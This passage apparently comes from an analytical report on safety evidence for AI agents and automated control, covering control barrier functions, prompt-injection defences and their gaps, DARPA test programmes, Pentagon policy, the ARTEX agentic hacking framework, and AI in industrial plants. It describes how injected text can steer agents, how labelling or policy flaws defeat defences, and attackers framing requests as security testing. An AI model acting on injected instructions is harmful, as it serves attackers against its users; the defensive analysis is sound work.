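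Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, it brakes at 2 m/s², and the decision program checks the distance every tenth of a second. The robot needs 0.16 m to stop and can travel 0.08 m between checks. The program therefore has to apply the brakes whenever the distance is below 0.74 m.

A control barrier function adjusts the speed gradually. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive whenever the machine is safe, and allow only commands that satisfy

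> dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

The left side is how fast h changes, and γ is a positive number called the gain. As h gets smaller, the machine must approach the limit more slowly, and when h reaches zero it may not go any further. If h starts at h₀, it is at least h₀ × e^(−γt) after time t, so it never becomes negative. When a command from the complex controller would break the rule, a filter replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't.

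For the robot, let h be its distance from the person minus 0.5 m, and let the gain be 2 per second. When the robot is 1.0 m away, h is 0.5 m, so it may approach at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s. At 0.75 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it is zero. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.6 m/s, the limit applies to their combined speed, so at 1.0 m the robot may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s.

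Now suppose the sensor reads 0.2 m too far. At a true distance of 1.0 m, the filter receives a reading of 1.2 m and allows 1.4 m/s. At a true distance of 0.5 m, where the robot should stop, it still allows 0.4 m/s. The robot can keep approaching until it is almost 0.3 m from the person. The mathematics is still correct, but the proof no longer applies because it depends on an accurate distance.

Engineers can allow for the error if they know its maximum. If the sensor is never more than 0.2 m off, they subtract 0.2 m from every reading. At a reading of 1.0 m, the robot may then approach at only 0.6 m/s. The robot moves more slowly, but the guarantee holds again as long as the error stays within 0.2 m. The calculation also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so a heavy robot needs a version that accounts for braking.

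The accounts-payable agent can use the same idea. Its backup is to hold all payments for a clerk, and the decision program could switch to that when the monthly total approaches its cap.

### What the proofs leave open

Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control rules out prompt injection when the data is labelled appropriately and the policies are correct. Both conditions are hard to meet. A company might allow payments to any account in its supplier register and forget that anyone can apply to become a supplier. Any payment to a fake supplier in the register would then comply with the policy. A solver can compare two sets of rules but can't determine whether either one matches what the company wanted.

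Labels can be wrong in less obvious ways. Costa and colleagues treated a data field as untrusted if at least one benchmark attack used it. This gave them a clear basis for comparison, but a real company has no list of future attacks. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent acted on a large amount, which counted as trusted data, without reading the untrusted description. In a real bank account, whoever sends a payment chooses the amount, so an outsider could trigger the password change. *Operationalizing CaMeL* raises a similar problem with the user's request, which CaMeL always trusts. If the clerk pastes a supplier's email into the request, the planning model reads it as an instruction.

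Information can also leak through what an agent does, even if no message contains a secret. Suppose the agent tells suppliers that payment is on its way only when the company's bank balance is above 50,000 dollars. A supplier who gets no message learns something about the balance. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this leak, because the secret affects which steps the agent takes. The theorem also doesn't cover leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would prevent leaks through the agent's choice of steps, but it would essentially forbid the agent from sending anything to outsiders after reading a secret.

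Faults in the trusted base can defeat any of these guarantees. If CaMeL's interpreter drops a label when it joins two pieces of text, outside data becomes trusted without anyone noticing. Someone with stolen bank credentials, which the malicious LiteLLM packages could have collected, can send payments without going through the interpreter.

Some harm is possible even when everything works as designed. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested another defence based on tracking data, and the benchmark counted one attack as successful. The user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted advice. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems had trouble with the same few cases and suggests that this is a limit of the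 whole approach.

This limitation matters more when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes 14 such benchmark cases, which a rule about types of action can't separate from legitimate work. For the accounts-payable agent, the obvious case is a genuine supplier that inflates its invoice. The account is in the register, the amount is under the payment limit and every label is correct, so somebody still has to compare the invoice with the order.

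## What does the evidence from national security show?

Some of the designs described so far have flown on military aircraft, and professional attackers spent weeks trying to break into one of them. Tallam's preprint makes national security its first case study but uses none of this evidence. Several of the figures it does give conflict with public records.

### Checking Tallam's figures

Tallam describes CODE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), as a system that processes more than five petabytes of sensor and signals data a day. According to the preprint, it finds anomalous patterns in 300 milliseconds, compared with five seconds for older systems. Tallam calls this a 93 percent speedup, although those times give 94 percent. The preprint's reference list expands the name as "Continuous observation, novel detection". DARPA's *CODE* expands it as Collaborative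 Operations in Denied Environment and describes software that lets a group of drones work together under one supervisor. The public record therefore contradicts both the name and the purpose that Tallam gives, and DARPA's page has no figures like those in the preprint.

The preprint's account of SHIELD has the same problem. According to Tallam, this DARPA programme trains models on adversarial examples and has cut misclassification under attack by 65 percent. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes a SHIELD programme against counterfeit computer chips. Its engineers designed a tiny component that sits inside a chip's package and proves the chip is genuine. The component contains an encryption engine and sensors that record tampering, and DARPA made it fragile so that nobody could remove it intact. This programme did not involve training AI models, though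 DARPA may have used the acronym more than once.

Tallam also writes that a Pentagon policy gives people 100 milliseconds to override every mission-critical AI decision, and that audits found 98 percent adherence. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers only weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its policy section sets no time window. A 100-millisecond window would also be too short to use, because people usually need at least 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on.

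Tallam gives the number of the White House's 2023 executive order on AI as 14086, but it was 14110. Executive Order 14086, issued in October 2022, covers signals intelligence. President Trump revoked the AI order six months before the date on the preprint.

Four other claims are unconfirmed but not contradicted. The cited documents may exist, but the references don't give enough information to confirm the figures. The last column of the table lists what a reader would still need to know even if the figures were right.

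| Claim in the preprint | Reference given | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The JARVIS intelligence system cut false positives by 70 percent | A journal article, without a link | How many real threats it missed |
| In a 2018 exercise, friendly-fire incidents rose 25 percent when human override took over 200 milliseconds | A Pentagon technical report, without a number or link | How many engagements there were |
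| In a MITRE study, tiny changes to drone images caused 60 percent misclassification | A MITRE technical report, without a number or link | Which model MITRE tested, and whether the changes would survive a real camera |
| A NATO draft proposes a million adversarial test cases per model | A draft at a NATO web address | Whether NATO adopted it, and who chooses the cases |

Tallam also mislabels the MITRE claim as poisoning, although the altered images were given to a finished model and not added to its training data. Tallam cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report for another figure, that it was unclear who had decided to use force in 18 percent of simulated engagements. That report is a legal and policy argument against fully autonomous weapons, so it is a strange source for simulation results.

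According to the abstract, the case studies "demonstrate measurable reductions in vulnerability". The only such reduction in the national security case study is the SHIELD figure, so that case study gives no usable support for the claim.

### What DARPA tested in CODE

The CODE programme produced evidence about autonomy under stress. At the time, each military drone needed at least one operator. With CODE, a group of drones assesses its own situation and recommends coordinated actions, which one mission commander approves or rejects.

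DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week test series in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. The drones searched for targets protected by a simulated air-defence system while the testers denied them radio contact and satellite navigation for long periods. In the final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 virtual ones (DARPA, 2019). During four runs, the test team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures.

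In its announcements, DARPA says that the drones carried out their objectives but doesn't say how many tasks failed. Even with that number, four runs would be too few to establish a failure rate. The real aircraft were stand-ins with about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA wanted to equip. The tests covered the loss of a signal, but DARPA describes no attempt to break into the drones' software or feed it false messages.

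The tests also exposed a difficulty with human approval. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact returned to its last programmed mission. A drone with CODE keeps pursuing the commander's objectives and adapts to what it finds, so an enemy who jams the radio also removes the approval step. The accounts-payable agent would have the same problem if it paid invoices automatically whenever the clerk's screen was down. The company can easily avoid this by holding payments until the screen works again, but a drone over hostile territory has no equally safe way to wait. Its commander has to decide before take-off what it may do alone.

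### Attackers against a verified helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS, 2012–2017) produced much stronger evidence about security. Its researchers wanted to know whether formally verified software could stop attackers from taking over a vehicle. They worked on ground vehicles, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

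*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer around seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4's developers have a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of code match their specification, and that programs in separate compartments can affect one another only through channels the engineers have set up.

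Verifying all of the helicopter's software would have been far too expensive, so the engineers put untrusted programs, such as the camera software, in their own compartment. Those programs had no channel through which to interfere with critical functions, so the engineers could leave them unverified.

In 2015, DARPA had professional attackers spend six weeks trying to hack the helicopter, starting with control of one compartment of its computer. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016), a Quanta Magazine article, reports that they could not break out of that compartment or disrupt the helicopter's operation, although at the start of the project they could have easily taken over the aircraft. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a course in Arizona by itself while malicious software attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe operation,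 and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

The attack test alone would prove little, because by the calculation used earlier for hired teams, one team's failure rules out only a success rate above 95 percent. Most of the confidence comes from the proof. The test was useful mainly for checking the proof's assumptions, such as that the engineers had configured the channels correctly.

Some of those assumptions concern the hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed flaws in common processors that let one program infer another program's data from small differences in timing. The seL4 proof doesn't rule out such leaks. It also doesn't cover false satellite-navigation signals or whether the mission is sensible.

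HACMS is good evidence for building an agent's sandbox on a verified kernel. But its camera software did not need access to the flight controls, so the engineers could cut it off from them completely. An agent that pays invoices needs a connection to the payment queue. A verified kernel can guarantee that the agent has no other route to the bank, but the company still needs checks on that connection.

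### Defences against deceptive images

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. The researchers worked on theory, defences and testing methods, mainly for models that interpret images, video and sound. Despite the programme's name, its best-known public results are testing tools, not a guaranteed defence.

One of these tools, Armory, runs attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions. Its scenarios include satellite images, speech recognition, simulated street scenes and poisoned training data. A shared test makes it harder for researchers to test their own defences against easy attacks, as they did with many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

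GARD also supported work on attacks in the physical world. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) presents more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patterns designed to make a model detect an object that isn't there. The patterns often failed because lighting, distance and angle were hard to control, but some worked, even against models that the designers had no access to. Several simple methods could flag the patterns as suspicious. But the photographs are a fixed set, so they don't test those methods against an attacker who adapts to them.

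GARD's results apply to errors of perception, such as a drone mistaking one vehicle for another. They are little evidence about agents that read documents and use tools. DARPA has since started another programme, SABER, to build a team that can attack AI-enabled military systems under operational conditions. This was necessary because most research on deceiving models takes place in laboratories, where the attacker can feed an altered image directly into the model.

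### A fighter flown by machine learning

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to test controllers trained by machine learning, after the controllers had competed in simulation. In 2020, one controller beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights.

The teams made 21 real flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In that time they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, partly because the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation. They moved gradually from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of up to 1,900 kilometres an hour.

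Pilots aboard could take over from the experimental machine-learning controller at any time, and separate safety limits could disengage it, an approach called runtime assurance. DARPA reported that the pilots didn't need to take over during the dogfights and that the controller obeyed the training rules, including those on minimum distance.

These flights show that engineers can safely test a controller they can't fully verify if they have a reliable way to take control away from it. They don't show how often a pilot would need to intervene. Even if no pilot had intervened in any of the 21 flights, the 3/n rule would still allow an intervention rate as high as about one flight in seven. The software also changed between flights, so the flights were not 21 trials of one system.

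The dogfights tested the controllers against an opponent who was trying to outfly them, but not against an attacker who might falsify their sensor data or tamper with their software. The aircraft fired no real weapons, and DARPA has not published who won. The controllers received positions and speeds as numbers and did not have to interpret text that might contain instructions.

### What the Pentagon requires

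Directive 3000.09 requires much more than the dogfights could provide. Weapon systems must work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or ask the operator for further input. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the system or its environment that call for new tests, which is sensible because software changes quickly.

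Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. When Department of Defense officials announced the directive, they also listed suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions among the requirements.

The tests are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence", but the policy section doesn't define this with a number. A senior official sets the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has to judge whether the tests were rigorous enough, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half.

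The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. An agent that summarises intelligence or writes software for a military network could influence a decision to attack and still fall outside the directive. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating as the Pentagon brings AI into weapons.

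Military doctrine is already moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an April revision of the targeting doctrine that envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones. But the doctrine treats human approval as a temporary stage, which matters to anyone who relies on it as a safeguard.

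The directive may also change. According to a Spanish version of the same report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Frontier models on defence networks

Large language models have entered defence networks mostly as office software. By July 2025, the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that initially offered Google's Gemini. Its ambitions have since grown, and in June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer said it was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to support commanders, according to NDTV.

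Before a product can run on a defence network, an official has to accept its risks and sign an authorisation to operate. The Pentagon assigns cloud services impact levels based on how sensitive the data is. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Assessors look at several areas, including encryption, access control, separation from other customers and who administers the servers.

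These checks are valuable, but they were designed for conventional software and mainly cover the environment around the model. An environment could pass all of them while the model inside it still follows an instruction hidden in a document. The Pentagon also has procedures for software that AI helps to write, and these took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

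Outsiders can learn little about how the models perform under attack, because authorisation files are generally not public. One exception is an exercise on military medicine that the Pentagon announced in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The exercise was useful for finding faults, but nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts, and it didn't involve agents with access to military systems.

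The developers' own security matters too. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* cites a December 2026 Financial Times report, based on unspecified security reviews, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its defences to avoid helping attackers. Both points are reasonable, but they leave a defence buyer relying on an assessment made without access to the systems and on a developer's assurance that outsiders can't check.

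### How fast attackers now move

Criminals and spies also use agents. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) says attackers are using language-model agents to automate stages of their intrusions. The best-known of these tools is ARTEX. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after others abused it. Copies still circulate, and researchers counted more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control consoles in early November.

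The FBI issued its own alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that this is the speed of the fastest cases, not an average. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google found similar speed in a separate campaign, where attackers took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials, all within six hours.

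Official statements confirm some incidents, while others rest on a company's analysis or on unnamed officials in the press:

| Incident | Source of the claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Numerous intrusions at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators | CISA, which responded to them | The number of incidents and the names of the agencies |
| Theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions | The FBI's alert | Who was responsible |
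| Attempts on more than 2,250 customer environments after a compromise at the software company ConnectWise | The FBI's alert; Microsoft blames a China-aligned group | How many attempts succeeded |
| Attacks on more than 200 organisations in 14 countries | The security company CrowdStrike, which blames a Chinese espionage group | Whether others can confirm the attribution |
| Breaches of CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems | US officials quoted by the New York Times | Who did it, and how serious the breaches were |

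The last row needs the most caution. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes the link to China as suspected, while Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* says China-linked hackers were "most likely" responsible. China denies involvement. Gulf News notes that the FBI's alert did not connect ARTEX to these breaches or attribute them to China. An earlier report said the CIA system was unclassified. MeriTalk reports that CISA's alert names no federal agencies, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

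News reports also differ on the ConnectWise attack. Infosecurity Magazine writes that it enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* refers to attempted sign-ins. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7 percent of the 2,250. CrowdStrike found at least nine compromised organisations among the 200 or more in its case, which is under 5 percent. Both counts are minimums, but even a low success rate gives an attacker many victims when an agent can try thousands of targets with little effort.

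CISA says that these tools do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they exploit. Least privilege, separated networks and installing updates promptly therefore still work. The South Korean institutions lacked even multifactor authentication. Refusals by any one developer's models are a weaker defence, because ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to many. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose inexpensive Chinese models that showed no observable guardrails when a request was presented as security testing.

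Faster attacks mainly undermine defences that wait for a person to act. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system can still take an hour. CISA advises organisations to choose who may contain an attack, and to approve and test the necessary steps, before one occurs. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Zurier (2026) quotes an industry specialist who makes a similar recommendation and adds that the people chosen also need the means to act.

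Automatic limits don't have this delay. MeriTalk reports that the security company Elastic found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. The accounts-payable agent's five-minute credentials would often have expired by then, although some attackers are faster. The two-day hold on payments to new accounts would also outlast a three-hour intrusion, unless the intruder's new privileges include the power to remove the hold.

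## What does the evidence from industrial automation show?

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have run for decades on controllers that nobody fully trusts. Engineers make this acceptable by adding a separate safety system that detects dangerous conditions and shuts the process down regardless of what the controller is doing. An AI controller can fit into the same arrangement, and its mistakes should then mostly cause financial losses rather than deaths. This depends on the safety system being separate from the controller in practice, and out of reach of anyone who attacks the plant.

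### Control and protection

Suppose a chemical reactor normally runs at 8 bar, and its vessel can withstand 15. The controller reads a pressure sensor and adjusts the heating to stay near 8 bar. The safety system has its own sensor, small computer and valve. If the pressure reaches 11 bar, the safety system cuts off the heat, and the controller can't override it. Simplex divides the work in a similar way, but a plant's safety system usually stops the process instead of taking control of it.

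IEC 61508, the basic international standard for such systems, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). If the function has to act less than about once a year, the level limits the share of times it may fail when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table shows how long one unit would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate the hourly limit by testing alone, calculated with the 3/n rule.

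| Level | Failures when called upon | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

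For SIL 3, the calculation is 3 × 10 million, or 30 million hours. A thousand identical units could accumulate that in about three and a half years, but only if they all worked under the same conditions.

Manufacturers don't rely on testing alone. They know from experience how often sensors, relays and valves break, so they can calculate the failure rate of a combination and add backup parts where the rate is too high. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines as having a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors. IEC 61508 mainly prescribes how to develop software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. A trained neural network fits neither approach well, because it has no parts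 with known failure rates and no written logic to review.

An ordinary controller doesn't need a SIL, but IEC 61508 then doesn't allow a company to assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Suppose the reactor's controller lets the pressure get too high once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one such occasion in 1,000. The vessel would then be in danger once in 10,000 years. If the company installs an AI controller that lets the pressure get too high once a year, the vessel would be in danger once in 1,000 years. A worse controller therefore makes the plant more dangerous, even though the safety system still works on 999 out of 1,000 occasions.

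The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the controller and the safety system share one pressure sensor, a single false reading can defeat both. An attacker who can reach both systems can also make them fail together on purpose.

### The attack on a safety system

In August 2017, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly. Investigators found that attackers had reached its safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and tried to alter them with malicious software called Triton. Some controllers detected a fault and went into their safe state, which stopped the plant. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges, which no court has tested, against an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The prosecutors alleged that the attack caused two emergency shutdowns and that the software was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing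 normal.

The controllers were certified for use up to SIL 3. That certification covered equipment faults and design errors, and the rate at which components break doesn't predict how often someone will try to reprogram the controllers. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes.

IEC 61508 calls for engineers to consider malicious action where it is foreseeable, and refers them to the IEC 62443 series of standards for guidance. Under IEC 62443, they divide a plant's network into zones with similar security needs and control every connection between zones. Safety equipment should have its own zone. The series also defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a zone should withstand, from someone who causes harm by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. RAND's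 levels for protecting model weights are also based on the kind of attacker. A plant can therefore have a SIL 3 safety function in a zone that would stop only a casual intruder, and nobody can convert the security level into a failure rate to include in the calculation above.

A company that lets an AI agent maintain its control software should be especially careful not to give the agent access to the safety controllers. If the agent's credentials also work on those controllers, anyone who hijacks the agent gets the access that the creators of the Triton malware had to break in to get. The agent doesn't need that access to run the process.

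### Government advice on AI in plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

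The agencies accept some uses of AI in plants. They describe a plant as a series of levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, for tasks such as spotting early signs of a failing machine. Language models are typically used at the business levels, possibly on data exported from the plant.

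CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. Suppose a chemical company has an agent that reads vibration data and contractors' maintenance reports and then orders spare parts. A malicious sentence in a report might cause the agent to order the wrong pump, but with a one-way link the agent can't stop a running pump. It could still report that a failing pump is fine, and an engineer might believe it. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.

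The agencies advise limiting AI's control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason not to depend on the person alone. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies leave the values to each plant, which is reasonable because safe limits differ between equipment such as water tanks and furnaces.

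Manual control is a good fallback only if staff can still do it. According to the agencies, heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the skills they need when it fails. A plant might therefore need to schedule regular shifts without the AI, although this would give up some of the savings.

The guidance is voluntary, and it reports no tests of whether plants that follow it have fewer accidents or successful attacks. Its worked example is a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and is intended to cut downtime by 25 percent. The only risk listed there is that the company might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure could be much more serious.

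### Standards are still catching up

Industrial plants don't yet have an established standard for using AI in safety functions. CISA and the other agencies note that international AI standards are mostly aimed at ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers three uses of AI. A company can put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help design a safety function. The second option, as in a reactor with separate control and protection, is the easiest to justify because the safety argument doesn't depend on understanding the AI.

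Putting AI inside the safety function is much harder. According to ISO/IEC, it is difficult to guarantee the performance of functions based on machine learning or to explain their behaviour. A model can misjudge important cases that are missing from its training data, and dangerous conditions are the most likely to be missing because they are rare in a well-run plant. If the model keeps learning after installation, its behaviour also moves away from what the engineers tested.

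TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and possible methods but sets no requirements. A successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to add them. According to the German standards body's entry for the first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements cover the same three uses and are to be applied together with existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series is the work of a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts and covers, among other subjects, how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

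### A distillation column in Japan

Tallam's preprint includes a case study on industrial AI, but it contains no measurements. Tallam discusses manufacturing, healthcare and finance in general terms, without naming a plant or describing an attack test. There is better evidence from real plants, although most of it comes from the companies that sell or use the AI.

The automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI controller run part of a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days in early 2022. The AI controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies introduced it in stages:

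1. Yokogawa built a simulation of the plant from its design information, and the AI learned to control the simulated column.
2. The companies checked the AI's choices against past operating data, including data from times when problems had occurred.
3. The AI proposed valve settings from live data, and operators entered them by hand. Experienced operators also judged whether the proposals made sense.
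4. The AI set the valves directly. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

According to Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, the AI operated only two valves and kept the liquid in the column within 5 percent of the target level. Conventional automation had not managed this, partly because weather changes disturbed the column, so operators had been adjusting the valves themselves.

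Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of testing. The companies observed no problems, although outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and reported that the AI used 40 percent less steam than manual control. These figures come from the vendor and its customer and were not independently checked. The steam comparison covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level.

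The record is good for a controller but far too short for a safety claim. If we treat the 35 days as 840 independent hours without a dangerous failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 280 hours under the 3/n rule. After a full year without a dangerous failure, it could still be as high as one in about four months. Demonstrating even SIL 1 would require 34 years without one. A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that the current model's reliability was "100%", but a record of this length can't establish that.

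It's also unclear whether the year of testing involved only one system. The 2023 announcement stresses that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The customer story describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Both could be true if the announcement meant the same basic model with some adjustments. But if the model changed, its developers can't simply add together the hours from before and after the change.

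The same employees said that if anything went wrong, they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, that presumably means adjusting them by hand again, since conventional automation had failed. Operators were nervous at first because the AI moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of, and they phoned to ask whether they could stop it. That caution is useful during a trial. The staff have since become comfortable with the AI, which probably means less stress and fewer interruptions, but they may also be slower to intervene when an unfamiliar move is a mistake.

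Yokogawa does not mention an attack on the system in any of its accounts. Rain and snow tested the AI under ordinary operational stress, but an attacker could choose the worst moment to interfere. An attacker who could falsify the liquid-level reading might lead the AI to a bad valve setting, and the separate safety equipment would then have to prevent an accident. The trial doesn't show whether the AI would detect a false reading or how well the plant protects its sensors.

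*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes earlier tests, also in Japan, at a real methanol distillation plant that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train its operators. The AI guided operators through changes in production and corrected its plan when conditions changed. During one test, the experimenters sprayed water on the column to cool it suddenly, as heavy rain would. A training plant is a good place for such tests, and researchers could also use one to try false sensor readings.

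### Google's cooling systems

Google first used AI only to give advice on cooling its data centres. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that following this advice had cut the energy used for cooling at a data centre by up to 40 percent. In 2018, Google announced that the AI was controlling cooling equipment directly at several data centres.

Every five minutes, a system in Google's cloud read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions if its confidence was low or they broke a safety constraint, and sent the best remaining ones to the data centre. A local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could take over at any time, and if the AI failed, the equipment switched to conventional rules. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment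 could handle, giving up some savings for reliability.

Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent after AI had directly controlled its cooling systems for several months. This figure comes only from Google, and it depends on how well the systems ran before. In DeepMind's later trials at two commercial sites, where AI also controlled real cooling equipment, the savings were smaller, at about 9 and 13 percent.

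The local check is the most important part of the design for security. Commands come from the cloud through a permanent connection to the building's controls, the kind that CISA and its partners advise plants to avoid. If someone took over the cloud system, the local constraints would still limit which commands got through, though they might not prevent harm from a series of permitted but wasteful settings. Google's announcement described safeguards against errors and lost connections, but no test in which attackers tried to misuse the AI or get a dangerous command past the local check.

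### Language models at the controls

The AI systems in the Yokkaichi and Google cases received numbers and returned settings. They took no text input, such as emails or maintenance reports, so they could not receive a prompt injection. A language-model agent would introduce that risk and respond more slowly.

Recent research has mostly tested language-model agents outside working plants. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) used them to control two heaters on a small laboratory kit. The agents held the target temperature about as well as a conventional controller, while another component checked their proposals and sent invalid ones back. The result shows that a language model can handle a slow process in a laboratory, but it gives no obvious reason to use one there, since a much cheaper controller did the same job.

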